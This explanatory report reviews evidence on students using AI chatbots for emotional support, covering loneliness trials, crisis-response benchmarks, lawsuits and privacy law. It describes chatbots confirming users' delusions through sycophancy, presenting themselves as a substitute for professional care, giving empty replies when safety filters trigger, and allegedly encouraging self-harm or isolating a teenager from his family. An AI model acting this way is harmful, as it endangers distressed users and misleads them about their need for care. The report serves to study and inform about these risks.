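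### A chatbot or a fellow student

Loneliness is one of the main problems people hope chatbots can ease. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Canadian researchers Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, others texted Sam, a chatbot the team had designed to be as supportive as possible, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

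Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It also fell by about 2% among those who journaled. Lead author Ruo-Ning Li said in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that the result surprised the team, who had thought the chatbot might be as helpful as a random student.

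A journal is a stronger comparison than a waiting list because students in all three groups had a small daily task and some reason to think it might help, so expectations are less likely to explain the result. But with about 100 students in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest difference between Sam and the journal. The results suggest that Sam was clearly less effective than a person and at most slightly more effective than the journal.

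Sam's replies don't seem to have been the problem. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the chatbot showed more empathy than the human partners and immediately improved students' mood, but its greater empathy didn't reduce loneliness. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago who studies social connection, thinks chatbots don't give people the sense that someone knows them.

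Another first-year may also have helped simply because they might say hello in the library or know about a party on Friday. If so, the experiment shows the value of meeting people in the first term, and a stranger in another city might have done no better than Sam. The experiment also doesn't show that chatbots fail at other things, such as calming a student before an exam.

The result seems to conflict with the Flourish trial, where students who used the app became slightly less lonely than those on the waiting list. But Sunnie encouraged students to do things with other people, and Cachia and colleagues suspect that this produced much of the social benefit. A chatbot may therefore reduce loneliness when it prompts a student to talk to a flatmate, but not when it only offers its own company.

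### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

Most of these trials tested purpose-built tools, but most students who use AI for support use general-purpose chatbots. Researchers have tested purpose-built tools on students since at least 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave 34 of 70 students Woebot for two weeks and gave the others a self-help e-book. Depression fell more in the Woebot group.

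Flourish ran on general-purpose models, and the Romanian team's chatbot was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with instructions based on a therapy manual. How far such results apply to ordinary chatbots depends on how much the developers' additions matter. Kai has exercises and reminders, and its system alerts a human support team if a student seems to be at risk. Shoshani told PsyPost that conversation is "only one layer" of Kai. ChatGPT might do nearly as well if the benefit comes mostly from getting a kind reply at midnight, but its users won't get the benefit if it comes from the other layers. The Kai trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because every user got the conversation and the other features together.

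In the largest experiment with general-purpose tools, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. Those who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the number of participants as 12,365 and adds that they generally found the conversations pleasant.

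Expectations probably don't explain this result, because someone who expects a chatbot to help should report feeling better. Fréget suggests that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. The dinner results give this some support, since dinners are a more concrete measure than a feeling.

There are still reasons not to apply the result directly to students. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of even a twentieth of a standard deviation, so a statistically significant effect could still be small. Participants also talked to AI because researchers had asked them to, whether or not anything was on their minds. Having to find a personal topic every day for a month might make anyone dwell on their problems, and the comparison group had no such task. A group that wrote a daily diary would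 have shown whether the AI or the daily introspection was responsible.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested much briefer use of a chatbot. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. The figure was 60% even for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. But when the researchers asked again after about two weeks, those who had received advice were no better off than people who had only chatted casually with the AI.

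It is hardly surprising that a single conversation had no measurable effect two weeks later, and 20 minutes with a counsellor might not have had one either. But the result does show that willingness to follow advice is a poor measure of the advice's value, since the 75% figure alone would have made GPT-4o look like a very successful adviser.

Hedrih (2026) reports on a longer study, which covered 12 months and included adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and using chatbots may have made people lonelier. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, so this is weaker evidence than the French experiment, but it points in the same direction.

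The French participants and the Israeli students both talked to AI regularly for weeks, but with opposite results. The Israeli students were distressed, had volunteered for support and got a structured programme, while the French participants were drawn from the general public and chatted about whatever they liked. Any of these differences could explain this. A student who uses ChatGPT when upset is more like the students in the Kai trial, but is using a tool more like the one in the French experiment.

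### Cost, hours, privacy and a first step to care

Supporters of chatbots often cite their low cost. A general-purpose chatbot is usually free to the student and needs no university staff, so even a small benefit would be good value if it reached thousands of people. But the saving depends on the alternative. In the Kai trial, a psychologist spent 18 hours with each group of 20 students, or 54 minutes per student, about the length of one ordinary counselling appointment. Kai also needs staff, because clinicians review conversations that its software flags. If the French result holds for students, free conversations with ChatGPT could be poor value.

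The argument about hours has better support. Students used Safespace most at hours when counselling services are closed, and Shoshani and colleagues think that help at the moment of distress is one reason Kai did better than weekly groups on anxiety. This is plausible because anxiety can come and go within a day. But Kai was also more private than a group and more tailored to each student. Researchers could test whether the hours mattered by giving some students a version of Kai that closed at five o'clock.

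Chatbots also spare students having to confide in people they know, and 92.4% of Kai users described it as supportive and non-judgemental. The trial may underestimate this advantage because students could join only if they were willing to attend a therapy group. Those assigned to one attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions. The trial therefore excluded students who would never talk about their problems in front of 19 others, and a private tool might help those students more than most.

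The weakest part of the case for chatbots is the claim that they can be a first step to care. In their registry entry, Shoshani's team predicted that Kai users would become less inclined to seek traditional therapy. That would be good for students who had recovered, but bad for those who felt just well enough to put off an appointment they still needed. The Safespace students had already reached a counselling service before they got the chatbot, so their experience can't show that it leads anyone to care.

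The students in greatest difficulty are largely missing from these studies. Shoshani's team excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The Swiss counsellors didn't offer Safespace to students they considered high-risk, and the Romanian team excluded anyone with a current disorder. These are sensible precautions, but surveys at Bath and elsewhere found the highest use among students with the worst mental health.

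One trial did include people with diagnoses. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes 106 Americans with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or an eating disorder who used Therabot, another purpose-built chatbot. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among those with depression. This figure compares people with their own earlier scores, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. Still, the result is some evidence that chatbots can help people with more than mild problems.

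## What can go wrong?

Most chatbot trials exclude people at risk of suicide, so researchers study the worst outcomes by simulating a person in crisis and scoring the chatbot's replies, or by feeding real conversations that went badly into newer models. Court filings and personal reports describe what happened to real people, but they are much harder to check.

### Wrong information

A chatbot composes a likely reply, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. It also has only the information the student types. Someone who asks how to come off antidepressants may forget to mention another medicine, which a GP would see on their screen. Errors matter because people act on the advice. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, three quarters of participants said they had done so.

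In an October 2026 lawsuit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT planned how she should reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

Clearly dangerous replies seem uncommon in tests. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content. But the test assumed American crisis services, so it can't show whether a model would give a British student a crisis number that works.

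### A missed or mishandled crisis

A chatbot can miss a crisis, or recognise one and still reply badly. A model whose training rewarded kind replies readily produces sympathetic ones, but has more difficulty asking directly whether someone is safe, calming them down and putting them in touch with a person.

*AI and Suicide Prevention*, a 2026 primer, describes a 2025 study of six leading models in which few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Ending the conversation leaves the person to cope alone, even though it may look cautious.

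Rein's team tested much newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. For each conversation, a clinician listed what a good reply should do and how much each item mattered. Three AI judges marked the replies, and they agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another. The median model scored 71.4% and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%.

When models fully recognised a crisis, they still missed at least one step towards practical help 35.3% of the time. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete responses and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, so only about 2% of all responses to recognised crises offered none. Models were weaker at calming the situation, where the median model met only 46% of the criteria.

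Longer replies also scored higher, though a distressed student may not read a long reply. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, more than twice the median, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

Safety filters can also cause a model to return an empty reply. Claude Fable 5's final reply was empty in 7.5% of attempts. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user was growing more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The rate fell to 1.7% with Fable 5.1. The researchers reached both models through a developer connection, so the ordinary app may behave differently.

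*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of six products between May and July 2026. The six included Character.AI and Replika, companion apps designed for relationships with a character. A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. Each of the 960 conversations had 20 turns, and another model flagged harmful behaviour by the chatbots, such as validating a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care.

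| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Average flags per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

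Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but it still received five or more flags in every conversation where the simulated person was planning suicide. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations.

The exact figures are uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the study doesn't report checking the AI judge's flags against human ones. The judge was also an OpenAI model, so it could have favoured GPT-5.5. With 120 conversations per product, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude could easily be due to chance, but the gap between those two and the companion apps is far too large to be. A student who picks a character called "Therapist" because it sounds safer than ChatGPT may be making a serious mistake.

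### Agreement with harmful or false beliefs

Training chatbots on people's ratings rewards agreement as well as kindness. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes the result as sycophancy, a tendency to confirm what users think instead of challenging it. If a student suspects that a flatmate is spying on them, a chatbot may reply sympathetically and treat the suspicion as fact. The student's next message and the chatbot's next reply then build on that assumption.

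In extreme cases, people develop delusions, which the press often calls "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that this is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has established that chatbots cause it. Someone already becoming unwell may start using a chatbot intensively.

The most realistic test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), uses 589 excerpts from conversations of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. For each excerpt, it gives newer models the conversation up to one of the user's messages and scores what they write next. In the original conversations, 86.2% of the scored replies showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies.

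That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they gave the same excerpts to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, it scored 50.3%. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress, and still a large one. Some other companies' models did much worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.1%, though the small Qwen3.5-9B scored about 13%. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, but Moore and colleagues found that later or larger models were not reliably better.

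### Weaker safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. At the start, its training is the main influence on how it responds to a worrying message. After hundreds of messages, the conversation also contains a long record of how the chatbot talks to this person, and the most likely reply is probably one that continues in the same way.

Moore's team tested the effect of longer conversations by giving the model earlier messages from the same conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. The model's delusion-related behaviour rose by about four percentage points for every 100 extra messages, even after the researchers allowed for how often its earlier replies had shown it.

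The extra messages came from conversations that had gone wrong with another model. Those conversations might not have gone as badly with a newer chatbot, so the test may overstate the risk for someone starting a new conversation. The test is more realistic for someone whose app switches to a new model during a long conversation.

Students can pass 350 messages in one conversation without using a chatbot heavily. A student who exchanges 20 messages with it every Sunday evening would do so in about four months. Most tests of how chatbots handle a crisis use much shorter conversations. The multi-turn conversations in Rein's study nearly all had three user messages, and models scored 68.5% on them, compared with 74.2% on single messages. The score may have been lower because the longer cases were harder.

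OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a test it wrote itself. The example it published involved requests for self-harm instructions. Refusing such requests is easier than noticing that a conversation has become steadily more hopeless over several weeks.

### Emotional dependence

Some people may become attached to a chatbot because it is always available, rarely disagrees and never needs comforting in return. Others may spend less time with people, even without becoming attached, because they no longer need to ask a friend for help.

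There is good evidence for a small effect of this second kind. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to have software block their access to AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Their mood and wider wellbeing did not measurably change.

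An effect of 0.10 is tiny for any one person. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the two-week group would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result also fits the French experiment, in which people who started having daily personal conversations with AI became lonelier.

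The difference lasted at least two weeks after the experiment ended, though this is less certain. Only 66% of the one-day group answered the follow-up, compared with 76% of the two-week group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most dependent on it.

Companion apps are more worrying, but the evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with Character.AI to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing about a year later. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and nobody assigned them to use the app. Some may have kept using it because their friendships were already fading.

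*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a more reassuring randomised trial, in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. A few people could still have become very attached without it showing in the average. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025, in which people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it at the start became more dependent.

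Dependence also leaves people vulnerable when a company changes or closes a product. Stamatis and colleagues report that after Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from the UK, 43 of the 272 former users who left usable comments expressed distress at losing it.

### Delay in seeking care

A student may put off seeing a GP because a chatbot has wrongly reassured them, or because talking to it makes the problem bearable for another week. A Florida pastor alleges the first in a lawsuit against OpenAI. He says inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

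Chatbots can also present themselves as a substitute for care. In Liao and colleagues' tests of companion apps, the judge flagged this about twice per conversation when the simulated person was thinking about suicide, and nearly six times when they were planning it. These counts are rough because the experts disagreed about this category more than about any other type of harmful behaviour.

If chatbots were keeping many people from professional help, some of those people should seek it when a chatbot becomes unavailable. After Ash became unavailable, only 4.9% of the former users surveyed relied mainly on the NHS and 8.1% on a private therapist. This is only weak evidence against chatbots causing a large delay in seeking help, because few people answered the survey and many users may never have needed treatment. A better study would compare how long chatbot users and non-users with similar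 symptoms wait before their first appointment.

### What OpenAI publishes, and what outsiders can check

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of its users show signs of serious trouble in a given week:

- 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.
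- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI had just updated ChatGPT with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It trained the model to recognise distress and encourage contact with other people, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks. It estimated these changes cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, although they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

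Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive safety notifications. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user seemed to need support. This could matter to students, most of whom are too old for parental controls.

Anyone can check how ChatGPT replies by sending it test messages, but the results depend on who sets the test. The updated GPT-5 scored 91% on OpenAI's own suicide and self-harm test, while Rein's team scored the later GPT-5.6 Terra at 76.4%. These scores don't show that the newer model is worse, because the clinicians in Rein's study used different criteria.

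The weekly percentages are much harder to check, because only OpenAI has the conversations. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures rare events can change the figures a lot. Suppose its system flags 0.15% of users, or 1,500 in every million. If it wrongly flags one in 2,000 people who have no suicidal intent, about 500 of those 1,500 are false alarms. It will also miss people who hint at their plans or say nothing. An independent team with secure access to a sample of the conversations could estimate both kinds of error, though the messages are extremely private.

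### The lawsuits

Families began suing chatbot companies in 2024, with a case against Character.AI over a teenager's death. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the American right to free speech protects a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). AI Productivity reports that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle similar cases, but a settlement sets no precedent for other courts.

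The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

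Both accounts of the chatbot's behaviour could be partly true. In tests, chatbots often give good advice and harmful replies in the same conversation, so 100 referrals don't rule out harmful replies elsewhere. Even if the chatbot did give harmful replies, a court would have to judge whether Raine would have lived without them, which is very difficult after any suicide.

Many of the other cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default model. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents some of the families, alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market without meaningful safety testing. In one case that did not involve a death, a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

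A California court has grouped many of these cases into a single proceeding in San Francisco. There were 33 on 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers told the judge in July to expect 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

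State governments are suing OpenAI too. Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. It may be easier to prove that a company misled its customers than that its product caused a particular death.

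### Cases and rates

Psychiatric Times (2026) counts at least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI's maker by the end of 2025, seven of them involving a suicide. The number of lawsuits has grown since then, but this doesn't show that harm has become more common. Lawsuits can come months after a death, publicity prompts other families to come forward, and law firms are setting up practices for AI suicide cases, as AEI, an American think tank, points out.

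Personal reports have the same limitation. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people sent to a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide.

People sent in these accounts because something had gone badly wrong, so the 55% rate of delusions among them doesn't apply to chatbot users in general, or even to everyone whom chatbots harm. ChatGPT appeared in 68% of the accounts, but it is the most widely used chatbot, so this doesn't show that it is more dangerous. Morrin and colleagues present the reports as an early warning, and say that the reports don't show how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

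A rate needs a count of everyone who could have been affected as well as everyone who was. OpenAI's 0.15% has both, at least in principle. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so if the October rate still applied:

900,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,350,000 people a week

Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the same rate to an earlier total of 800 million users and got 1.2 million. At a university where 15,000 students used ChatGPT in a given week, the rate would mean 22 or 23 students. Students may differ from other users, so this gives only a sense of scale.

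Many of these 1.35 million people were probably suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have got help because of what it told them, so the figure is not a count of people it has harmed. Even a small failure rate would matter, though. If ChatGPT replied badly to 1% of them, that would be 13,500 people in a single week. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total, because some people would be counted in several weeks.

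Waterman mentions the American lawsuits alongside the Bath survey, but together they can't show how often AI support harms users. The survey counted students who used AI for support, whether or not it harmed them, and the lawsuits describe alleged harm without counting users. Even a good trial can miss a rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 71% chance that nobody was seriously harmed in a group of 336, the number of students who used Kai.

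## What happens to what a student tells a chatbot?

A conversation with a chatbot can leave a record of a student's problems on a company's servers. Suppose a student at Bath opens the free version of ChatGPT on a phone and types, "I have been having panic attacks since term began." The app encrypts the message before sending it, so whoever runs the Wi-Fi can normally see only that the phone connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI's servers then decrypt the message to produce a reply. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, which also covers the UK, the company collects the message along with the student's account details, IP address, type of device and time of use.

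ChatGPT keeps the conversation until the student deletes it. It may also save a memory, such as a note that the student has panic attacks, to use in later chats. Conversations and memories have separate delete options, so deleting one may leave the other.

People probably read very few messages, because there are so many. But OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read chats to investigate abuse, answer support requests, deal with legal matters or improve its models. Users can opt out only of the last of these.

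If the student has left the training setting on, OpenAI may also use the message to train future models. Another user is very unlikely to see the message as a result, since models mostly reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data. But deleting the chat later doesn't undo the training, as Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* acknowledges for its chatbot, Claude.

The main chatbots have different rules for personal accounts:

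| Chatbot | How long it keeps chats | What can remain after the user deletes a chat | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats needed for safety or legal reasons, and de-identified training data | Depends on the user's settings |
| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes this | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" |
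| Copilot | 18 months | No exceptions listed in Microsoft's FAQ | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats flagged for breaking the rules, for up to two years, and de-identified training data, for up to five | Only if the user's settings allow it |

If a student deleted the message the next morning, how long it was kept would therefore depend on the company. OpenAI would normally delete it from ChatGPT within a month. If a reviewer had already seen it in Gemini, Google could keep it for three years, although Google promises in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* to disconnect chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Disconnecting the account protects a single sentence about panic attacks quite well, but does much less for a long conversation that mentions the student's course, hockey team and ex-boyfriend,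 which is a good reason to follow Bath's advice and leave out identifiable details.

Students can reduce, but not eliminate, the data that companies keep. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. When Keep Activity is off, Google stores Gemini chats for 72 hours and may still have people review some of them for safety. Microsoft doesn't let users of the personal version of Copilot opt out of human review.

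### Court orders

A court can override a user's decision to delete a chat. The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over copyright, and in 2025 a US judge ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary", and said only a small legal and security team could see the stored data. Its duty to keep saving new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Users who deleted chats about their mental health could hardly have foreseen that a copyright case would affect them.

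The police or a court could also seek a particular student's chats, for instance in a harassment case. They might not need OpenAI's help, because the chat history is usually on the student's phone.

### Advertising

ChatGPT had begun showing ads in the UK by June 2026, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules*. The ads appear only on the free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* rules out ads near conversations about mental health and says advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

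A conversation entirely about panic attacks should therefore have no ads. But under OpenAI's *Ad policies*, a passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily exclude a chat from ads. A student who asked for a revision timetable and briefly mentioned panic attacks might still see one.

The ban also covers only where ads appear. If a student agrees to personalised ads, OpenAI can use past chats and memories to choose them, and it's unclear from its help page whether this includes past chats about mental health. Microsoft can also use Copilot history to personalise ads if the user's settings allow it. Google doesn't currently use Gemini chats for advertising.

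### Personal and university accounts

Signing in with a university account changes who is responsible for the message. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller. OpenAI's American company is the controller for a UK student's personal ChatGPT account. Jisc's *Microsoft Copilot and data protection* (2024) explains that Microsoft is a processor when a student uses a university Copilot account. The university is normally the controller. The University of Northampton, for example, names its own IT department as the controller for Copilot.

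University accounts have stronger protection against commercial use. Microsoft doesn't train its underlying models on chats from these accounts. ChatGPT Edu, the version OpenAI sells to universities, has no ads, and OpenAI doesn't train on its chats by default.

The university may be able to read students' Copilot chats. Microsoft says it logs the prompts and replies in university Copilot accounts, and that IT administrators can search and view them. The University of Bath's *Staff Guidance on the Ethical and Legal use of GenAI* (2025) recommends Copilot partly because, with a university login, it "does not collect chat logs". Microsoft runs the service, so its description is more likely to be right. Bath may have meant that Microsoft doesn't collect the chats for its own purposes, but a student could easily take the guidance to mean that no record exists.

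Oxford gives all its students ChatGPT Edu. The University of Oxford's *GenAI FAQs for students* describes the accounts as private in normal circumstances, but students may have to hand over their chats in certain investigations. A few OpenAI staff can also review content if the system detects, for example, a plan to harm someone else. According to OpenAI's privacy policy, administrators of business accounts can access users' chats. If this applies to Edu accounts, Oxford's rules, rather than any technical barrier, keep the university from reading students' chats.

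The University of Oxford also warns that chats are subject to freedom of information law. That law has an exemption for personal data, so a journalist could not normally use it to get a student's messages about panic attacks.

Whether a university account or a personal one is more private depends on whom the student is worried about. A student who doesn't want a company to train on their messages would be better off with the university account. A student nurse who fears that the university will question their fitness to practise might prefer a personal one. An IT administrator is unlikely to browse students' chats without a reason, but the university also marks students' work and handles disciplinary cases.

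### Exposures so far

Fast Company reports that in one known exposure involving university accounts, Luc Rocher, an associate professor at Oxford, could see information about other people's ChatGPT Edu projects, including how often they had used ChatGPT on a project and when the conversations began. From this metadata, not the text of the conversations, he worked out that a student was using ChatGPT for an article they planned to submit, which the student confirmed. Similar information about a personal project could reveal that a student had started talking to ChatGPT every day just after a break-up.

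Some users have exposed their own conversations by mistake. In 2025, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results because people had shared them by link and ticked a box that made them searchable. OpenAI then removed the option.

Chatbot conversations have been stored under court order and exposed by accident. None of these incidents involved a hacker stealing students' conversations from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, or an employer using them to reject an applicant. Both remain possible, and a theft would be especially serious because it could expose so many people at once. A similar theft affected patients of human therapists in 2020, when a hacker used stolen session notes to blackmail tens of thousands of patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company.

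For most students, the most likely privacy breach is probably a flatmate or partner picking up their unlocked phone and opening the chat history.

### Health information under UK law

The message about panic attacks is health information, which UK data protection law classes as "special category data". To use any personal data, a company needs a lawful basis, such as a contract with the person or a legitimate interest of its own. For health information, it must also meet one of several extra conditions, and the most obvious one for a chatbot is explicit consent.

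OpenAI's legal basis for answering messages is its contract with the user, and its basis for training models is legitimate interests. Neither is among the extra conditions for using health information, and the table of legal bases in its privacy policy doesn't list a separate condition for it. The company could argue that people who choose to type about their health have consented. But explicit consent means clearly agreeing to a particular use, and telling a chatbot about panic attacks isn't obviously an agreement to let the company train its models on that message. A regulator or court would have to settle this.

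Microsoft tells Copilot users not to share confidential or sensitive data, including anything that might reveal their health status, unless they are happy for Microsoft to use it. Such warnings are sensible, but they don't remove the company's legal duties, which apply to health information whether or not it asked for it. They are also hard to obey, since a student can't get help with panic attacks without mentioning them.

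Students have the right to get a copy of their data, correct it, have it deleted, and object to uses based on legitimate interests. A company normally has one month to respond, and a student who is unhappy with the answer can complain to the UK's data protection regulator. Asking for a copy of a chat history is fairly straightforward, but the other rights can be hard to use:

- Once a company has separated a chat from the student's account, it may be unable to find that chat again to delete it.
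- The student is unlikely to know whether a reviewer has read a particular chat, and so may not realise that there is anything to object to.
- UK law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK, but enforcing it against a company in San Francisco is harder than against one in Bristol.
- If the student also describes a flatmate's panic attacks, the flatmate has rights over that information but probably has no idea that OpenAI holds it.

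### What a counsellor or doctor must keep confidential

If the student told a university counsellor about the panic attacks instead, the counsellor would have a duty to keep this confidential. The counsellor would probably make a note and might discuss the case with a supervisor, usually without naming the student. University counselling services don't normally tell tutors what a student has said, or even that the student has come. A GP would add the panic attacks to the student's medical record, which other NHS staff involved in their care may be able to read.

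Counsellors usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session. They may tell someone else if they believe the client or another person is at risk of serious harm, and they normally try to get the client's agreement first. Doctors can also disclose information to protect other people from serious harm. If only the patient is at risk, doctors usually respect an adult's refusal to have the information shared, as long as the adult is able to make that decision. Panic attacks alone would fall well short of either exception.

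A court can order a counsellor or doctor to hand over notes, just as it can order a company to hand over chats. In England, conversations with a therapist don't have the special legal protection that conversations with a lawyer have.

OpenAI and counsellors differ more in what they can share without a court order. OpenAI's policy allows it to share data to protect people's safety, which resembles the serious-harm exception to counsellors' confidentiality. But the policy also allows sharing if OpenAI decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms, and lets the company transfer data to a new owner if it is sold. A counsellor who disclosed what a client had told them because the client broke the service's rules could face a complaint to their professional body.

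Chatbots have some privacy advantages, and some students choose them for that reason. A student can use one without the conversation going into their medical record and can delete most chats, whereas patients usually can't have accurate entries removed from their GP records.

### An experiment with privacy messages

In a survey of students, Fan and colleagues found that those who worried more about privacy tended to trust AI mental health services less and had less intention of using them. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* reports an experiment on the effects of reassuring people about privacy.

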